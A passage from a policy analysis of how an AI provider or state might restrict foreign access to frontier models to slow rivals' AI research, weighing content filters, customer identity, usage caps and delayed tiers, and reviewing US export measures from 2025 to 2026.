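It also intrudes the most on privacy. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web pages and the contents of connected applications, so text the customer never typed can trigger a block. According to AI News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust-based AI access*, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic to models of this class, though it promises to use the data only for safety and not for training. A hospital might not be able to accept that for patients' letters, and a foreign ministry would be leaving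 its papers with a rival state for a month. Anthropic offers Opus 5 without retention, and that model also lacks the filter for frontier development.

A provider could look at who the customer is instead, as Anthropic did when it barred Chinese-owned firms. This requires much less reading of anybody's work. It is also crude, because one company may run both an AI laboratory and a chain of shops, and a ban on the company takes the model away from both. Knowing the customer also does a great deal for the accuracy of a filter, because real cases are so much more common among AI developers. Suppose one session in five at known developers is frontier research:

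| Whose sessions the provider filters | Sessions | Real cases | Caught | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1,000,000 | 500 | 450 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 31% |
| All customers, with a much better filter | 1,000,000 | 500 | 450 | 100 (0.01%) | 82% |
| Known AI developers | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 8 (0.1%) | 99.6% |
| Known AI developers, with a much worse filter | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 (5%) | 82% |

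The last row is the realistic one, because an AI developer's harmless work looks more like AI research than a florist's work does. Even so, the filter in that row can make mistakes 500 times as often as the one in the second row, and a similar share of its alarms will be correct. The provider also would not need to scan the hospital's or the florist's sessions for AI research.

Relying on identity requires the provider to know who its customers are, which burdens people without a well-known employer, such as independent researchers and students. Its usefulness also depends on how well the provider knows who is behind each account, and the continued use of Claude in China showed that this knowledge is incomplete.

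Anthropic already uses identity to let trusted people past its filters. It has verification programmes for security professionals and life-science organisations, but its help pages list none for AI research. Such a programme would be harder to design. A drug company can show that it is not a terrorist group, but a rival AI developer can be lawful and well run and still be the customer that Anthropic wants to exclude. The test would therefore have to be whether the applicant competes with Anthropic, and critics like Ball would see that as proof of their suspicion. A state provider would find this easier, because the agreement could name the recipient's developer in advance.

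The third signal is the volume and pattern of use, such as how many sessions a customer opens, how long its agents run and whether they run overnight. The provider can collect this data without reading any content, though it still reveals details such as the size of the customer's engineering team and when a project enters its final weeks. By itself it is weak evidence of AI research, because a bank moving thirty years of old software to a new system would also keep hundreds of agents busy day and night.

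Volume is much more useful when the provider adds up a customer's flags before acting on any of them. The recipient's 500 researchers open 5,000 research sessions a day, and the filter that catches 90 per cent would flag 4,500 of them. At a software company of the same size that does no AI research, it would flag about five of the 5,000 sessions. Even a filter that caught only a tenth of the real cases would flag 500 sessions at the first company and five at the second. So a filter far too inaccurate to block single requests could still identify which customers do frontier research.

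This reasoning assumes that mistakes happen at random, and many would not. If the filter mistakes the hospital's fine-tuning for frontier research once, it will probably do so every day, and the hospital's count will rise like a developer's. Somebody would have to investigate the accounts with the highest counts by asking the customers or reading a sample of their sessions. Those customers would lose some privacy, but a small staff could carefully review a few dozen accounts, which nobody could do for 1,450 sessions in every million.

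Counting also takes time, and the recipient keeps whatever help it gets in the meantime. At the speed of 1.2 from the earlier examples, a month's delay before the provider cuts off the researchers would give them an extra 0.2 months of research. That is a small loss over a two-year agreement, and waiting would spare most customers an interruption to their work. For cyberattacks or biological weapons, a single answered request could be enough to cause the harm, so a provider has good reason to accept many false alarms. Help with AI research does harm slowly, over thousands of sessions, so the provider has time to find out who is asking.

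The hypothetical offer's terms do not forbid the 500 researchers to use the model, so the provider would have no grounds to act on what it found. If the provider added a ban, it could enforce it fairly well against the recipient's main developer, whose name it knows. A university department that trains small models and publishes everything it learns could also do work useful to the developer, but the ban would be harder to enforce there because nothing would distinguish the department's requests from the hospital's.

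## Delayed and restricted tiers of access

A provider that cannot reliably tell when a recipient is using its models for AI research can limit the recipient's access for all uses, and hope that this slows research more than it hinders other work. An access tier sets who may use which model, when, for what and how much. The hypothetical offer has a single generous tier, which gives the recipient the newest model on the same terms as domestic customers. The provider could replace it with one of four more restrictive designs, or a combination of them.

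### Four designs

With a delay, the recipient always gets a model some months older than the one on sale in the provider's own country. This weakens premise 2, because the recipient's researchers work with an older agent than the leader's do. A long enough delay also makes premise 4 false, since the recipient could then download an equally good model. The delay also affects everyone else in the recipient state. A hospital gets an older model, and a bank may have to defend its network with a weaker tool than its attackers have.

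Under capability limits, the recipient gets the newest model without its research functions. The provider can filter requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, or train the model to be poor at AI work. This design targets premise 5. The recipient loses help with anything that resembles AI development, such as fine-tuning a small model for doctors or building one for the national language. A state that wants its own AI industry may value this help most. A narrow filter, however, leaves the recipient's AI researchers nearly all the help they get with ordinary code.

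A usage cap limits how many agents an organisation can run at once. It weakens premise 1, because researchers who have to share a few agents speed up less. In the earlier example, a researcher's 20 hours of coding took 4 hours with an agent. If agents run only while somebody is working with them, 500 researchers need 2,000 agent-hours a week, which 40 agents can supply in a 50-hour week, so the cap would have to be below 40 to slow the researchers down. With a cap of 20, the agents could do only half the coding, and the researchers would work 1.19 times as fast as without agents, instead of 1.47 times. With a cap of 10, they would work 1.09 times as fast.

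A cap of 1,000 agents would therefore not slow these researchers, although it would stop the recipient from using tens of thousands of agents to search for better training methods overnight. Even the cap of 20 might not slow them, because 12 agents could do the work if the researchers queued tasks to run at night and at weekends. A cap that low would also severely limit a software company with 500 programmers, or a bank replacing thirty years of old code.

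The narrowest design gives the recipient finished products and no general model. The recipient country's hospitals might get a program that drafts discharge letters, and its schools a tutoring program. This weakens premise 5 more than a filter does, because the provider only has to recognise the uses it permits. An AI researcher gets almost no help from these products, unless one of them includes a chat window that answers any question. But the country's companies could not build their own products on the model, and the provider would decide which of the country's problems to build products for.

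Under the American chip rule of November 2026, a data centre needs no licence to serve Chinese companies if its computing power runs only a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. The rule defines such a system as a tool used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, so a system that generates new content does not qualify. An online shop can use the exemption for its recommendations but not to train a language model.

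| Design | Premise it attacks | What the recipient loses | What still helps its AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2, and 4 if the delay is long | The newest model, for every purpose | Whatever lead the hosted model has over open ones |
| Capability limits | 5 | Help with fine-tuning, national models and safety research | Ordinary coding |
| Usage cap | 1 | Large automation projects | Everyday use of agents, unless the cap is very low |
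| Finished products only | 5 | Every use the provider has not built a product for | Almost nothing |

Delay is the easiest of the four to run because the provider only has to track dates and identify customers, without reading their work.

### The delay arithmetic

Suppose that after a closed model goes on sale in the provider's own country, the best open-weight model takes g months to match it, and the provider waits d months before offering it to the recipient. The hosted model is then g − d months ahead of what the recipient can download. If d is at least g, the offer gives the recipient nothing it can't already get.

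The speeds assumed earlier turn this into research. The newest released model makes researchers 1.38 times as fast as they would be without AI, and each month of age takes off 0.02. Over the two-year agreement, each month by which the hosted model leads the open ones gives the recipient 0.48 months of extra research, counted at the pace before AI (24 × 0.02). These are the results for open-weight lags of 4 and 9 months, which lie near the two ends of the estimates made in 2026:

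| Delay (months) | Marginal uplift, lag of 4 | Extra research, lag of 4 | Marginal uplift, lag of 9 | Extra research, lag of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 1.9 months | 1.15 | 4.3 months |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.08 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Delaying access reduces both the recipient's incentive to sign and the speedup to its AI research, because both depend on the hosted model's lead over the free alternative. If the free alternative is 4 months behind the frontier, the recipient has a reason to sign only when the delay is under 4 months, and access on those terms also speeds up its research. If the lag is 9 months, the provider has more room to bargain but also more to lose. Access after a six-month delay, which gives the recipient no reason to sign when the lag is 4 months, adds 5 per cent to its research speed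 when the lag is 9.

Delay also protects the provider's lead only up to a point, because a recipient that is refused the new model uses an open-weight one instead. In these examples, the leader has each model internally three months before release. If open-weight models lag releases by four months, the recipient's model is seven months older than the leader's. At the start of the agreement, a recipient twelve months behind would then cut its gap by 0.08 months every month, compared with 0.15 if the provider sold it each model on release. If the lag were nine months, the open-weight model would be twelve months older than the leader's, and the gap would hold steady. How well a long delay protects the lead therefore depends on the open-weight developers, whom the provider does not control.

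Open models seem to trail frontier models by more on long tasks than on short ones, which makes delayed access look worse. Suppose a provider delays its hosted model by six months, hoping to help users such as hospitals without speeding up AI research. If open models are four months behind on the questions a hospital asks but nine months behind on the long jobs that researchers give to agents, the hosted model would be worse than a free download for the hospital and would still give AI researchers some speedup.

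The lag between open models and the frontier can also change during the agreement. If the two sides agree to a six-month delay while open models trail by nine months, and the lag then falls to four, the hosted model will be two months behind the best open one. It becomes worthless, and the recipient has no reason to keep the agreement. The provider could instead promise a fixed margin, such as a model two months ahead of the best open one. That would give the recipient about one extra month of research over two years whatever the lag, but both sides would have to accept a test of whether a model is two months ahead. A state also seems very unlikely to give up large training runs for such a small gain.

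Finally, the recipient may have other reasons to want an older hosted model. It would run on the provider's chips, so a state with few chips could serve millions of people without building data centres. The recipient may also value the provider's support, security and price. These benefits would speed up its AI research only by freeing some of its own chips. However, other companies host open models and would compete for the same customers.

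### Tiers by country

The largest attempt to sort countries into tiers of access was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted chips and model weights. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, in January 2025, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three tiers. Eighteen countries in the top tier, mostly close allies or makers of semiconductors, could buy advanced chips freely. Countries in the bottom tier, those under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal.

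Most countries were in the middle tier. Each could import chips equivalent to 49,901 Nvidia H100s through 2027, and individual companies could get more if they met strict security conditions and cut supply ties with China. The placements caused offence, with Poland and the Baltic states in the same tier as Yemen.

The framework also included a BIS control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Published weights were exempt, so a developer in a middle-tier country could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights.

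Alongside preventing chips from reaching China, the framework aimed to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10²⁶ operations in a training run. The hypothetical agreement's cap uses the same number and reflects the same concern about other countries' AI development. The chip allocation would not have been enough to enforce this aim. At the speed assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 60 days, so a government that put its whole allocation in one place could have reached the threshold. Such a country would have stayed behind mainly because American developers would have moved on to much larger runs.

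On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, whose requirements it considered stifling (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

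The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule says the framework "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. It removes the country tiers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also sets a lower threshold for needing a licence. The old framework let companies export more than twice as much computing power without one, according to WilmerHale.

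### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, the United States controlled the chips used for AI models but not the use of models already on sale. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government early access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The arrangement was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

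Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A state that plans to offer tiers of access first needs a way to identify which customers belong in each tier.

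The stated reason was security. Lutnick's letter referred to technologies essential to national security, and the dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways round the safeguards. A senior official later blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). That account comes from one side of a quarrel dating from the spring, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. None of the reported reasons concerned foreigners using the models for AI research.

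The administration relaxed the order in stages. By 27 June it was restoring access for chosen companies, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that it lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review.

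The effect on any foreign developer's research must have been tiny. Even if a recipient had switched from the newest closed model to an open one four months older, it would have lost 8 per cent of its speed for 18 days, or about a day and a half of research. Anthropic may have lost more. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that people born abroad make up as much as 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories. Many of them are now citizens, so the order would have covered a smaller share, but a long ban on foreign nationals could slow the leader's research and so shrink its lead.

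### The GPT-5.6 preview and the unpublished framework

While the order on Anthropic was still in force, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, citing security concerns (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release.

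OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners on 26 June. The government had to approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview was limited to the United States, according to the headline of AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI described the restricted preview as a short step taken at the government's request, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and businesses. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

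Foreign customers had a twelve-day delay. That is far too short to protect a lead, and nobody claimed it was meant to.

The executive order also called for a permanent framework for handling such models. The administration finished it at the start of August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

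Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration. In his earlier article there, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he calls the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. He concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. He objects that no law sets the criteria and no court can readily review them.

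According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the executive order tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations, and this benchmark determines which models qualify for the framework. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office gets its power to evaluate models from a published law.

In the hypothetical offer, the provider promises access for two years. But if a company's right to sell abroad depends on a test that foreign governments cannot see, the recipient cannot judge whether the next model will arrive on time, or at all.

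### British testers lose access and regain it

In September 2026 the restrictions extended to the UK, one of America's closest allies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. According to press reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until an American review was complete. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. In a letter published in September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

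The White House reversed the block by 12 October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which relied on a report in The Telegraph. Narayan confirmed that day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It is therefore unclear how much testing the block prevented.

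AISI does not build frontier models. Its staff use early access to look for dangers in other developers' models, so withholding a model from them does not help America's lead in AI. The episode shows that an ally's claim to access can be weak even when the ally is doing the provider a service.

### Cyber risk and AI research

The American measures aimed at other countries' AI development restrict chips, while those that restrict the use of models are based on cyber risk or unspecified security grounds.

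| Measure | Dates | What it restricted, and for whom | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework | Issued January 2025, abandoned May 2025, repealed November 2026 | Chips and closed weights, for most countries | Diversion to China, and other countries' AI development |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Use of two models, for foreign nationals | Cyber risk from a jailbreak |
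| GPT-5.6 preview | 26 June to 8 July 2026 | Use of one model, for all but about 20 partners | Security concerns |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Finished August 2026 | Unpublished | Cyber ability, on a classified test |
| Block on AISI | September to October 2026 | Testing of new models, for British officials | An American review |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Since 19 November 2026 | Rented computing power, for companies based in China and other embargoed countries | Evasion of chip controls |

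The only known gate on using a model for AI research is one that Anthropic, rather than a government, put in Fable 5. The secret framework could contain another, but nothing in the executive order behind it suggests one. Nor does the latest official step, a meeting on 3 December between the White House and the companies that had signed its voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to introduce minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems unexpectedly. These controls would apply equally to a model that only Americans could use.

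A cyber review might also delay the release of a model that is good at AI research, since hacking and writing training code both draw on programming skill. But the government clears the model once the company has repaired its safeguards against hacking, which leaves the model's ability to do AI research unchanged. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.6, which the government cleared in the same month that OpenAI credited it with saving several weeks of post-training work. A recipient abroad who was waiting for the cyber review to finish would have received that research ability too.

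Cyberattacks and rivals' AI research also call for different tiers of access. A short delay helps against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time to fix the flaws that the model finds, but it does little against a rival's research, which goes on for years. Concern about rivals' research also gives a provider no reason to exclude British safety testers or most of the foreign customers whom the June order cut off.

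### What cut-offs cost the provider

Critics argue that every cut-off gives other countries a reason not to depend on the provider. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the events that followed the June order, starting with Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, the developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, began advising its customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they would control their own fate.

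As with GLM-5.2, these models came out so soon after the order that it can have affected little more than their timing and marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The Chinese open-weight share of traffic there rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The order was less than three weeks old when they wrote, so it can hardly have caused that rise, and low prices are a likelier explanation.

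RUSI found more durable signs. A group of British companies including BAE Systems announced that it would build what it called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, and the European Commission published a package of measures for technological sovereignty, though planning for both must also have started earlier. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence. But Narayan, the minister who had just won back Britain's access, said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

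Early in 2025, CSIS had predicted this reaction to the Diffusion Framework. It expected middle-tier countries to slowly assemble good-enough AI tools of their own rather than rebel or turn to China, and to rely on open-weight models because the framework exempted them. Few of these countries had ever been likely to build a frontier model, but CSIS's strongest point was that they would still resent being told they may not try.

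The counterargument is that the lead is worth the resentment. CSIS describes this view without endorsing it. The United States may think the spread of advanced AI so dangerous, and AI that matches human abilities so near (two or three years away), that it would accept alienating the middle tier. On this view, the loss of trust would take years to do damage, and the lead will matter sooner. Chicago Policy Review adds that middle-tier countries have poor alternatives. Europe lacks the capital markets, cheap energy and large cloud companies to train one frontier model after another, and dependence on China would probably be deeper and harder to contest. These countries may therefore complain but stay with the United States.

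By the delay arithmetic, refusing the hypothetical recipient for two years deprives it of 1.9 months of extra research if open models trail by four months, and 4.3 months if they trail by nine. The leader would need about 1.3 or 3 months, respectively, to do the same research at its current speed. Three months could be valuable to a leader that meant to spend them on safety work, but the provider gains them only by refusing a recipient with hundreds of researchers and tens of thousands of chips. Refusing the state with twenty machine-learning engineers, or a foreign hospital, loses just as much trust and gains nothing. The reply is therefore a much better justification for turning away a few customers than for an order against all foreign nationals.

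Customers who leave would also have to strengthen the open models a great deal before refusing access reduced the lead more than granting it would. Suppose their money and data shortened the open-weight lag from nine months to seven. The refused recipient would gain about one month of research over two years from the better open models, but would still be 3.4 months short of what hosted access would have given it. Every other follower would also gain that month, including rivals the provider never meant to help.

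The larger harm may be that some agreements are never signed. The provider offers access so that the recipient will accept a cap on training runs, and a recipient that reasonably fears losing access has little reason to accept one. Suppose the recipient came to rely on the hosted agent and lost it after a year, with no replacement ready. With open models four months behind, it would by then have gained about one month of research compared with using an open agent from the start. If it then needed more than about seven weeks to set up an open agent, working without AI in the meantime, it would end up behind where the open agent would have taken it. A careful recipient would keep an open agent ready, and switching coding agents can be quick. Hospitals and ministries that had built their procedures around the provider's model would take much longer to switch.

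Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington agree on terms of access with its allies in advance. The allies would know what determines their level of access, when it can end, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. In return, they would accept common cybersecurity standards and limits on passing the technology on. Revocation would become an emergency measure instead of a routine source of leverage.

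Such a guarantee would add little research risk. If the provider promised three months' notice before any withdrawal, a recipient that had broken the agreement would keep its advantage for those three months. With open models nine months behind, that is worth about half a month of research (3 × 0.18). Cyber risk is harder to manage under such a guarantee, because the provider could not wait three months to respond to a dangerous flaw in a model's safeguards. It would need an exception for security emergencies, such as the order of 12 June. A recipient would want to know who decides what counts as an emergency and how soon it would regain access.
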